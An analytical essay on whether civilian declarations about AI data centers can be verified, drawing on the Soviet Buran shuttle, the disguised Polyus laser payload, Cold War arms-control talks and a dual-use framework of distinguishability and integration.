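# Civilian declarations and general-purpose AI: the Buran case and what verification can add

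## Declared purpose, dual use and verification

A civilian declaration is a statement by a state or a company that a technology serves peaceful purposes. Governments have made such declarations about reactors, rockets and satellites, and they now make them about the computers that run artificial intelligence. Much of this technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so the declarations can be hard to check. For example, the Soviet Union presented its space shuttle Buran as a vehicle for cargo and crews, but the decree that founded the programme listed military aims. A declared-purpose regime is a set of rules under which permission or trust depends on the owner's stated purpose for a technology.

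When a company builds an AI data center, a building full of specialised chips, its government may declare the site civilian. The same chips could run an army's targeting software. A rival state trying to tell whether the site's use is civilian or military has only the declaration, some satellite pictures and its own suspicions to go on.

In March 2026, Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, attacked two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon after. Iranian state television said the aim was to find out what part the centers played in enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that it is unclear how a drone strike would establish that. Seven weeks later, *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, still found no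 public information on whether those sites had contributed to military operations. US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). Egypt Independent reported that the Bahrain site was attacked again in July.

### What the chips do

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. They differ from gaming graphics cards mainly in that they pass data to one another faster, which lets thousands of them work on one problem. A cluster is a set of these chips working together, and a data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. A workload is a job run on a set of chips.

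A model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers. Chips run data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller scale with new data, such as aerial photographs for a model that has to recognise vehicles. During inference, the model takes in a question or an image and produces an answer, while the weights stay fixed.

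None of this arithmetic is inherently civilian or military. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI chips, points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Often the same model serves both civilian and military purposes. Several news organisations have reported that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. Claude runs on Amazon's cloud (Fortune, 2026), and a bank's customer-service chatbot may use the same weights.

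Some armed forces keep their computing separate from civilian systems. Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers, in Iowa and Virginia, for the US Department of Defense, according to The Intercept (2026). Google describes a looser arrangement in which the Pentagon uses both isolated networks and the ordinary public cloud, depending on how sensitive the data are. A company can declare a site civilian in good faith and be wrong, because it may not know how its customers use the site. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that outsiders and even insiders may be unable to establish what a shared data center supports. Google executives had worried that they could not tell how the Israeli military was using their services.

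"Dual use" has two meanings here that are easily confused. Every AI chip is dual use in the sense that it *could* do civilian or military work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* uses the term for a data center that *does* host both. A rival state wants to know whether a data center actually hosts both, but inspecting the chips shows only that it could. How hard it is to close this gap depends on how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart (distinguishability) and on how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy (integration), which affects how much else an inspection would reveal.

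### Four claims in one declaration

"This data center is civilian" makes at least four claims at once:

1. **Object:** what the thing is. So many chips of a certain type, connected in a certain way, drawing so much power.
2. **Control:** who owns the site, who operates it and who rents time on it.
3. **Current use:** which workloads are running now.
4. **Intention:** what the owner means the site to do, including next year or in a war.

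A computing cluster can easily be civilian in its control, current use or planned use without being civilian in all three. An army can rent time in a commercial data centre, which leaves control civilian while the use is military. A defence ministry can own a cluster that runs only payroll. A cluster can run weather forecasts while its government has a plan to requisition it.

Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Just Security argues that the deciding terms for data centers are "use", which refers to the present, and "purpose", which refers to the future. A contract between Amazon and a military is not enough to make a data center a target, because the particular building must be serving the armed forces or be expected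 with near certainty to do so. In the analysis's example, a center that only stores personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers makes no contribution to military action. Past use does not count either. Amazon's Indiana site, which has 500,000 chips, helped to build Claude, but Ioannis Kalpouzos of Harvard Law School told The Intercept that its status would depend on what it was doing when the bomb fell, such as fine-tuning a military model's object recognition.

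Physical inspection works well for checking claims about the object itself. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, confirm that a plant matches its declared design and verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material inside. Inspectors at a data center could likewise count chips, read serial numbers, trace cables and meter the power. They could only partly verify claims about control. They can ask for leases and customer lists, but a customer who rents through a cloud account leaves no physical trace in the building.

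A Verifier can learn little about how chips are currently being used by walking through a data center. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run longer in a different arrangement, but a sample of the uranium will show the higher enrichment. A chip that switches from a military job to a civilian one looks the same as before. To learn what it did, a Verifier needs measurements taken while it ran, records, or access to the code, data and weights.

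No instrument can measure intention. Carlson (2022) writes in *IAEA safeguards* that "purpose" in nuclear treaties means intention, and that the IAEA may judge an intended use from the facts available to it. That inference can be sound, but the IAEA keeps it separate from its technical work. According to the IAEA glossary, when analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, they do not judge whether the state intends to take any of them.

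### Provers, Verifiers and declarations

Research on AI verification borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that must show it keeps a rule, and the Verifier is the party that checks. A company can be the Prover and its regulator the Verifier, or both can be governments. Shavit assumes the Prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption matters because a decent chance of detection deters such a Prover, but better sensors will not stop a state that is willing to cheat openly.

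Declarations in this literature cover much more than civilian purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners and users of large clusters report their clusters and what they ran on them, including the weights, data and training code, through technology designed to keep those secrets from leaking. The Verifier then has four failures to look for. The Prover may describe a workload falsely. It may truthfully describe a workload that breaks the rule, for instance by reporting a training set that contains forbidden biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices. It may run unreported jobs on a reported cluster. Or it may have a whole cluster that it never reported. The regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a Prover needs only one of these methods to work.

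All of this assumes a rule about measurable properties of models, data and code, and "civilian" is not obviously such a property. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules one might verify, perhaps through limits on weapons data in training. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, but their methods target work that occupies thousands of chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the task of locating chips from the task of verifying that nobody uses them for a prohibited purpose. It then replaces purpose with a proxy that an inspector can measure, namely whether the chips are carrying out a large training run.

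Diversion means redirecting a declared item or material to a use or user that the rules forbid. Carlson argues that in nuclear safeguards a forbidden use is enough, even if the material never moves. By the same reasoning, diversion in AI includes both smuggling chips and running a forbidden job on chips that never left their rack. The closest nuclear parallel to the forbidden job is what the IAEA glossary calls misuse, in which an operator secretly irradiates unreported uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium, while the reactor stays at its declared location.

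Undeclared use covers any work that the owner had to report and did not, including harmless work. A company might hide a workload to protect a trade secret, for example. An undeclared workload is therefore evidence that the owner broke a reporting duty, but it suggests a military project only if other evidence also points to one.

### Finding out and acting on it

Verification produces a finding, and enforcement is the response to it. The nuclear system assigns them to different bodies. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must refer any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council. By Carlson's count, this had happened with six states by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

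For AI, Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attack. For an ambiguous finding, they suggest first requesting clarification, then moving through focused investigation and closer inspection to a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. The response also depends on when the violation is found. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that if a Verifier detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the finding still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

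### Two kinds of error

A Verifier can go wrong in two ways. It can clear a military project, or it can accuse a civilian one.

The chance of avoiding the first error depends partly on how much the Verifier checks. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips in a very large cluster are working on an undeclared military job, and that examining a chip always reveals this. The chance that *n* random checks all miss is 0.99 to the power *n*. It takes 23 checks to reach a 20 percent chance of detection, 69 to reach 50 percent and 230 to reach 90 percent, which are the three levels that the IAEA commonly uses in its sampling plans. According to the glossary, the real chance of detection can be lower, because examining a defective item does not always reveal the defect. This is the main difficulty with AI chips, because examining every chip in the building will not help if a military job looks like a civilian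 one.

False accusations increase with the number of civilian sites. In a hypothetical example, suppose 100 data centers are declared civilian, but five hide military work. A check that catches 90 percent of military sites and wrongly flags 10 percent of civilian ones would flag, on average, 4.5 military sites and 9.5 civilian ones, so about two in three accusations would be false. A stricter threshold for accusations would reduce false alarms but miss more of the military sites.

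Which error is worse depends on what follows from the finding, and existing rules differ. Under the law of armed conflict, on the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian. Nuclear safeguards are stricter. Their definition of diversion includes the removal of material "for purposes unknown", because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb and a requirement to prove one exists would be impossible to meet. Carlson cautions that the Board still cannot infer guilt from ignorance alone, that diversion has to be more likely than not, and that the Agency must seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers. Even so, given the same thin evidence about a data center, it could be right both to forbid an air strike and to demand closer inspection.

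Measurement cannot determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors' visits also created opportunities for spying. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley observes that neither came from seismology. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

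In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model of inspection to argue that one verification system can give more ambiguous evidence than another and still do better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. The unambiguous evidence that American officials used to want about Soviet compliance was therefore not necessarily the best thing to ask for.

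## What Buran was said to be for, and what the archives show

Buran's official role, carrying spacecraft, cosmonauts and supplies to orbit and back, was genuine, but it was only the last of four objectives in the founding decree. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued the decree on 17 February 1976, and it stayed secret for almost 30 years, until it appeared in a Russian book about the project in 2004. In the translation given in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, the objectives come in this order:

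1. to counteract what "the likely adversary" was doing to expand the military use of space;
2. to carry out tasks for defence, the national economy and science;
3. to conduct military and applied research in support of "space battle systems", with weapons based on known and new physical principles;
4. to place spacecraft in orbit, service them and return them to Earth, and to carry cosmonauts and cargo to and from space stations.

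The decree also directed the Ministry of Defence to set the technical specifications. It required a vehicle that could carry 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the capacity of the American space shuttle. Boris Chertok, a senior control engineer on the programme, gives the same figures in *Valentin Glushko, N-1, and NPO Energiya*, a chapter of his memoirs, which NASA published in English.

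Buran's military aims are documented, though popular accounts often say they are unknown. Good evidence is lacking on which weapons or satellites Buran would have carried, how many, and when. The enthusiasts' page *Purpose of the Buran shuttle* describes laser and missile platforms that Buran would have launched and refuelled, and a rotating drum in the payload bay for releasing nuclear bombs. It cites no document for the bombs. RussianSpaceWeb's *Buran reusable orbiter* describes the military roles as hypothetical and says that the vehicle's tasks were uncertain from the beginning.

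The participants' recollections fit both parts of this account. Chertok and Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who headed the bureau that built Buran's airframe, both described the programme as military from the start. The cosmonaut Oleg Kotov said much the same in an interview reported by Gizmodo. But the officials who ordered heavy launchers disagreed about what the armed forces needed. At a meeting in August 1974 that Chertok reconstructs from memory, the minister for the space industry said that a 30-ton launcher was needed above all for the Defence Ministry's reconnaissance satellites. The deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, objected that the heaviest of these satellites weighed no more than 12 tons and that the ministry did not need 30. Valentin Glushko, the chief designer, then assured everyone that the ministry ardently supported the 30-ton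 figure. This dispute was about an expendable rocket and took place 18 months before the decree, but together with the vague list of payloads, it suggests that the Soviet leadership chose to match an American capability before working out how to use it.

The decree deserves the most weight of all this evidence because it was written at the time, in secret, for the people who had to carry it out, with no foreign audience to impress.

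Buran flew once, on 15 November 1988. It carried no crew, circled the Earth twice and landed itself on a runway 206 minutes after lift-off. Either a cargo carrier or a weapons carrier could have made that flight. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the Defence Ministry then realized that the system had no purpose that could justify its cost. Launching about 20 tons on Buran would have cost an estimated 270 million rubles, compared with 5.5 million on the existing Proton rocket. Funding ran out in 1992.

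### The payload called Polyus

Buran's rocket, Energia, had flown once before, on 15 May 1987. It carried Skif-DM, a test model for an orbiting laser meant to destroy American anti-missile satellites. Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* tells the history of Skif-DM, drawing on research by Konstantin Lantratov, a former press officer in the Russian space industry.

The planned weapon was a carbon dioxide laser of about one megawatt. Such a laser gives off hot gas, which has to be vented without pushing the spacecraft off target. Skif-DM was meant to test the vents, along with a radar and a low-power laser for aiming. It carried inflatable balloons to stand in for enemy satellites, but not the main laser.

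The designers realised that American analysts would detect a large release of carbon dioxide in orbit and quickly conclude that it came from a laser, so they replaced the carbon dioxide with a mixture of xenon and krypton. This mixture would react with the charged gas around the Earth and make the craft look like a civilian geophysics experiment. This is the most troubling detail in the story for anyone who hopes to verify a civilian declaration, because the designers knew which measurement would expose them and changed its result.

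In January 1987, weeks before the planned launch, Mikhail Gorbachev's allies in the Politburo pushed through an order that forbade the crucial tests. Skif-DM could go into orbit, but it could not vent its gas or release its targets. A weapons programme had built the craft, but under this order its flight would have involved hardly any weapons testing. Current use and intention, two of the four claims in a civilian declaration, therefore differed for the same spacecraft.

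Skif-DM did neither. After separating from the rocket, it was supposed to turn around before firing its engines, but a software error made it keep turning. It fired its engines in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific.

The public statements left out the laser. *The Polyus's flight* reproduces, in a rough translation, the announcement by TASS, the Soviet news agency. The announcement presented Energia as a universal launcher for large spacecraft and scientific work. It admitted that the payload had failed to reach orbit, but did not mention a military purpose. Arms Control Wonk's *Polyus Skif* notes that official announcements called the satellite a "mock-up". Its public name was Polyus, meaning "pole", and according to *Polyus / Skif-DM* its official task was to conduct experiments in the upper atmosphere. Much of this was accurate, since Energia was a general-purpose launcher and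 "mock-up" is a fair word for a laser station without its main laser, so a foreign government could have confirmed most of the announcement and still been misled.

Technicians also painted "Mir-2", the name of a proposed civilian space station, on the side of the craft. Lantratov thinks this may have been meant more to advertise the design bureau's next project than to fool spies. An earlier case of a civilian label on military hardware is clearer. The Space Review recounts that between 1973 and 1976 the Soviet Union launched three Almaz stations, which were crewed reconnaissance platforms, under the name Salyut. Its civilian stations had the same name.

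### How Soviet analysts read the American shuttle

The United States also described its shuttle as a civilian vehicle, but Soviet analysts did not believe it. They first doubted the promised savings. NASA had said that a reusable shuttle would make launches about ten times cheaper. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet space research institute, recalled in 1995 that his staff had checked the figures and found no saving.

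The planned traffic also puzzled them. By Mozzhorin's figures, American expendable rockets had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and bringing nothing back. The shuttle was supposed to make 60 flights a year, carrying 1,770 tons up and 820 tons down. His researchers could think of only one cargo that would need to come down so often: experimental laser and particle-beam weapons, which could be tested properly only in space and would have to return to Earth for adjustment.

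Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, started from similar facts and arrived at a bomber. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* sets out their 1976 study, which reasoned roughly as follows:

1. **Economics.** The orbiter itself made up about two thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so an expendable rocket of the same size could carry about three times as much payload. In orbit the shuttle was also clumsy. It could change its speed by at most 190 metres per second, while an expendable upper stage of the same mass could manage more than 2,000. Any real advantage therefore had to lie in the flight through the atmosphere.
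2. **Cross-range.** This is the distance a returning craft can travel to either side of its path. The shuttle's wings gave it 2,040 kilometres, against 200 to 500 for a capsule, and it was the Pentagon that had asked for this.
3. **Return payload.** The shuttle had to be able to land with 14.5 tons on board. It could lift exactly the same mass into a near-polar orbit from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The authors concluded that military flights from Vandenberg had determined the design, and that the larger payload from Florida was a by-product.
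4. **Launch site.** By their reckoning, every available launch direction from Vandenberg would take the shuttle over Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on its first orbit. It would arrive from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north.

The cross-range figure follows from the Earth's rotation. An orbit takes about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turns by about 22 degrees. At Vandenberg's latitude, that moves the launch site some 2,000 kilometres to the east. To land back there after a single polar orbit, a shuttle would need to cover about that distance sideways. The mathematicians were right that the requirement was for single-orbit flights, but wrong about the reason. The National Space Society explains that it was usually meant for emergencies in which a shuttle had to come straight back. It adds that the Air Force could in theory have used the same capability to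 launch, release a payload and land before anyone in the Soviet Union knew what was happening.

The study used these premises to work out an attack on Moscow. The shuttle would enter the atmosphere at 110 kilometres and, four minutes later, drop a bomb from 67 kilometres. The bomb would hit the city after another three or four minutes. After dropping the bomb, the shuttle would pull out of its dive, fire its engines to leave the atmosphere again, and glide back to California.

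This plan had an obvious flaw that the study did not address. The shuttle's payload bay was on its back, and the doors could not open during re-entry. The study's documentary evidence was also weak. It cited an American report as describing the Defense Department as the shuttle's main user, but the report had called it only an important one. The study also drew on two published flight plans for single-orbit missions. Day writes in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* that it treated these as support for the bombing theory. However, NASA had designed both flights to avoid Soviet territory, and had since dropped them from the shuttle's requirements.

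Their economic analysis held up much better. The shuttle never became cheaper than expendable rockets, and Chertok estimates that American forecasts of the cost per kilogram were too low by a factor of 60 to 100. The mistake was to assume that the Americans knew this too and that the published justification was therefore a lie. In fact, NASA and its backers believed their own optimistic figures. A rival that rules out incompetence will mistake an honest error in a declaration for deception.

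The study's treatment of civilian missions is harder to excuse. It acknowledged the scientific value of Spacelab, the European laboratory that would fly in the shuttle's payload bay, but called the civilian flights from Florida a "good cover" for military ones from Vandenberg. On that reading, no amount of civilian activity could have counted as evidence against a military purpose, because an honest programme and a good cover story would produce the same flights.

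Their own experience probably also shaped the result. Sikharulidze had worked on re-entry paths for Soviet lunar spacecraft, which dipped into the atmosphere, bounced out and came down again, much like the imagined bomber. The Soviet Union had also tested a weapon that would enter orbit and approach the United States from the south. Lozino-Lozinsky, who had spent years designing a small spaceplane, called the report "nonsense" when they presented it to him.

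Still, the suspicion had some basis. The Pentagon was publicly known to be an important customer, and by the mid-1980s the shuttle was launching classified military satellites. Soviet negotiators had raised the shuttle in talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. In 1978 William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, warned that shuttles climbing north over the Soviet Union from Florida would resemble missile launches, and that a severe Soviet response could not be ruled out if one broke up on the way. "Civilian" was an incomplete description of the American shuttle too. The two mathematicians were wrong about how much of the programme was military and about the weapon they imagined.

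### Why the study did not cause the decision

Several veterans of the Soviet space programme said this study led directly to Buran. Boris Gubanov, the chief designer of the Energia-Buran system, wrote in his 1998 memoirs that Mstislav Keldysh, the institute's director and president of the Academy of Sciences, sent a report based on the study to the Central Committee, and that Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then ordered countermeasures.

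The dates rule this out. The government issued the Buran decree on 17 February 1976. The institute printed the first version of the study on 26 February, and Keldysh signed it on 24 March. About two dozen copies went out to other organisations, starting only after he signed. Day credits the historian Bart Hendrickx with pointing out, in a 2007 book, the five-week gap between the decree and the signature.

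The study's conclusions are unlikely to have reached the leadership before they were printed, even though the work had begun in early 1975. In his own memoirs, Sikharulidze describes Keldysh as sceptical at the outset and still reluctant when the team came to brief him, which must have been in late March 1976. Keldysh had set aside half an hour, but he stayed for two and a half hours and came away convinced. Emil Popov, who took part in many of the high-level meetings before the decision, told Hendrickx in 2005 that the study had played no role. Gubanov became chief designer only in 1982 and had not been involved. The historian Asif Siddiqi suggests that officials used the report to strengthen support for a decision they had already taken.

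The broader suspicion did matter. In June 1974 six institutes, including TsNIIMash, had jointly concluded that a Soviet shuttle made little economic sense, yet by mid-1975 it was central to Soviet plans for human spaceflight. Alexander Bashilov, who later ran the bureau that built Buran's airframe, told Smithsonian magazine for *White Elephant* that "naturally we assumed" the American shuttle would deliver nuclear weapons or attack Soviet satellites. Nobody has yet established who persuaded the leadership. The Space Review points out that it is unclear when TsNIIMash did its military analysis, and that outsiders do not know what Soviet intelligence thought of the shuttle. Most of the story comes from memoirs and from histories by the organisations involved.

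Whoever made the case, the outcome was perverse. The United States gave a mostly accurate account of its largely civilian vehicle, and the Soviet Union responded by building one with explicit military aims, which it then called a transport.

### What American satellites saw

The United States had its own evidence about Buran, independent of what Moscow said. Its reconnaissance satellites followed the programme for years, as The Space Review's *The sounds of distant thunder* recounts from declassified reports. In 1978 they photographed new construction at the Baikonur launch centre in Kazakhstan, and analysts concluded that it was for a very large rocket. By the early 1980s the CIA expected that rocket to carry something like a space shuttle, mainly because the Soviets were building a long runway nearby. In March 1983 a satellite photographed the shuttle on top of its carrier aircraft, which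 had slid off a wet runway near Moscow and got stuck in the mud. In December 1984 another image showed a second shuttle in a hangar.

Secrecy slowed this down but did not stop it. The Soviet Union tested Buran's heat protection on small unmanned spaceplanes, which it announced only as numbered Kosmos satellites. In March 1983 an Australian military aircraft photographed Soviet sailors recovering one from the Indian Ocean, and the pictures circulated worldwide. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the next one came down in the Black Sea to preserve secrecy. The public could also follow much of this. According to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, unclassified photographs had already convinced many people that the Soviet Union was developing both a small spaceplane and a large shuttle.

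The analysts made mistakes even about the hardware. They estimated the new rocket's thrust at 42,300 to 44,600 kilonewtons, about 50 percent above the real figure of 29,000. They had mistaken the site for a launch pad, but at that stage it was a test stand, which had to hold down a rocket at full power for much longer. A small winged object at an engine test centre called Kurumoch, taken as an early clue that a shuttle was coming, had nothing to do with Buran, and Hendrickx still does not know what it was.

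Later images could correct these errors about size and function, but they could not establish what Buran was for. A runway, a hangar and a vehicle with a large payload bay would look the same whether the bay was going to hold a space station module or a weapon. The decree required one vehicle to do both kinds of work, so even a perfect photograph of Buran could not have shown which of its four objectives came first. The payload would have been better evidence, but Skif-DM shows how much its builders could do to disguise one. American intelligence's conclusions about Skif-DM remain classified.

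### Limits of the comparison

No treaty required the Soviet Union to declare what the Buran programme was for, or entitled foreign inspectors to look inside the payload bay or ask for the specifications. Soviet officials could therefore call the vehicle a transport without risking a penalty. By contrast, an arms control treaty restricted where the Soviet Union could build radars like the one at Krasnoyarsk, whose purpose was also disputed. Because Buran involved only an unverified assurance, we cannot infer from it how a declaration would fare if the state that made it had also agreed to inspections and stood to lose something by lying.

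The Buran case also cannot show how often civilian declarations are false. Buran is well known partly because its description was misleading, and historians can prove this only because the decree became public after the Soviet state collapsed. Honest declarations attract less attention, and some dishonest ones may never be discovered.

The hardware differs as well. Buran was a single programme backed by one government, and every launch was visible from space, so an analyst watching Baikonur knew when there was something to look at. A commercial data center may run work for thousands of customers at once, and a new job starts without any visible event.

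## Why civilian and military uses can be hard to tell apart

A photograph can usually show what a battleship is for, but it could not show what Buran was for. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use such differences to explain why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so the label explains little by itself, and they measure two properties instead.

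The first is distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian uses. It has four attributes:

1. **Physical characteristics.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and materials. A microscopic pathogen with both medical and military uses offers an observer very little to look at.
2. **Development pathways.** Some military and civilian products come from the same equipment and techniques. Others need separate designs and production lines, which makes switching expensive.
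3. **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s, space rockets stood on open launch pads, while many nuclear missiles sat in underground silos.
4. **Conversion speed.** If it takes years to turn a civilian asset into a military one, other states have years in which to notice.

The second property is integration, meaning how widely a technology is used. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread further. Integration can differ between the military and the civilian economy. Armies use artillery widely, but it has few civilian uses apart from avalanche control. Chemical weapons are confined to a few specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

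When a technology is integrated into many military and civilian products, inspectors can learn things unrelated to the treaty they are checking. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes none. They might learn the weak points of other military drones that use the same parts, or estimate how many drones the country could build in a war. They could also pick up trade secrets, such as the design of a power system. Nuclear technology is less integrated, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

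A Verifier therefore needs closer access when distinguishability is low, and granting that access is more dangerous when integration is high. The table shows the four combinations and how many historical episodes Vaynman and Volpe assign to each.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement (2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970) | Inspections could expose secrets, but states can often do without them (16 episodes, including warships and aircraft) |
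| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections and can often tolerate them (6 episodes, including nuclear technology) | States need intrusive inspections and will not accept them (5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones since 2006) |

They call the bottom right-hand box the "dead zone".

### How strong the historical evidence is

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform. To catch omissions, they checked the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed negotiations. They identified 24 technologies and counted five of them twice because these changed character over time, for a total of 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

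That record is less impressive than it looks, because the theory's predictions are loose in the categories that matter most here. For niche technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, it predicts "modest" prospects for agreement. The paper counts both the nuclear agreements, which have intrusive inspections, and the failure to limit rockets before 1970 as strong support. The dead zone contains only five episodes. For one of them, motor vehicles, the paper's results list neither an agreement nor an attempt at one, so governments may not have wanted limits.

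A bigger problem is that chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 receive identical codes but different placements. Both are coded as having civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, a niche role in the armed forces and widespread use in the economy. Yet chemical technology goes in the box where inspections are tolerable, and biotechnology goes in the dead zone. This placement fits the outcomes, since the chemical weapons treaty has an intrusive inspection system and the biological one has no verification protocol, but the codes alone would not have predicted it. The two properties still describe well what makes checking difficult, but they are less reliable for predicting whether states will reach an agreement.

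### Rockets became easier to tell apart

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore asked for extensive inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

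Over the next few years, space launchers and missiles became less alike. Space launchers grew larger, continued to burn liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of support equipment. Missiles moved into hardened silos and eventually onto mobile launchers. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. In the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit intercontinental missiles.

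Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the rockets, pointing out that the 1971 intelligence estimate emphasized physical differences and separate launch facilities. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) had used the same two negotiations to illustrate the effect of better outside monitoring, in this case by spy satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because telling the uses apart required both a visible difference, such as a silo, and a satellite that could photograph it. For AI, this means that better sensors will not be enough if military and civilian computing continue to look alike.

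### The shuttle in the anti-satellite talks

Civilian and military uses of space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence was good at working out which. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but contained no verification provisions, because US officials expected their own intelligence to be sufficient. In the 1970s spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more tasks.

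The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon between 1968 and 1971 and resumed testing in 1976. President Carter proposed talks in March 1977, while the Pentagon sped up its own military space programmes. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the Office of Technology Assessment, the two sides met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979.

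Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown in space, on the list of banned anti-satellite systems, but the Americans refused. A White House memorandum of May 1979, which Vaynman and Volpe quote, said the shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". But American officials struggled to devise provisions that would let Moscow verify this. The assurance was about how the United States would use the shuttle, whereas inspecting the vehicle would have shown that it could reach a satellite and work on it, which nobody disputed.

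The Americans had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft. In a 1982 assessment, the CIA concluded that the officially peaceful Mir space station would give the Soviet military cover for research on anti-satellite and other weapons.

It is harder to say how much the shuttle contributed to the failure of the talks. The State Department's *Preface* to the published American records cites two obstacles, technical definitions of anti-satellite capabilities and Moscow's insistence that the agreement cover the shuttle. The records also show other disputes. In his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, written in about March 1979, Cyrus Vance reported that the Soviets were especially concerned about whose satellites the agreement would protect, and whether it would protect "illegal" ones, such as satellites broadcasting directly to the public. Vance thought both issues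 could be settled.

The two sides also disagreed about self-defence. The Soviet side wanted an exception that would let a state attack a satellite engaged in a "hostile act". Robert Buchheim, the chief American negotiator, objected in a *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* of May 1979 that the exception would approve in advance the acts the agreement was meant to ban. His Soviet counterpart, Oleg Khlestov, replied that a state might have to deal with a dangerous satellite within minutes, while withdrawing from a treaty would take weeks or months.

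Even so, the talks were not obviously deadlocked. On 17 May Vance told the Soviet ambassador that the Vienna round was making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). The round ended in June when both sides felt they needed to consult at home. The historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, attribute the suspension first to the wait for ratification of the SALT II missile treaty and then to the events in Afghanistan at the end of 1979. They also note that Washington was in effect asking for concessions without offering anything equivalent. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the problem of telling peaceful craft from weapons had stalled the talks well before Afghanistan. That problem was real and unsolved, but several other disputes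 were also open and a draft was under way, so the record does not show that it was decisive.

In August 1981, four months after the space shuttle Columbia's first flight, Moscow proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. In a White House memorandum, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with the State Department that Columbia's performance may have been the immediate reason.

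The clearest support for the theory comes from 1984, when the Reagan administration cited both obstacles in explaining to Congress why it opposed a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. It argued that compliance would be impossible to verify because systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It added that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". However, the administration was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, so it had another reason to emphasize these obstacles.

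### How much a declaration changes the odds

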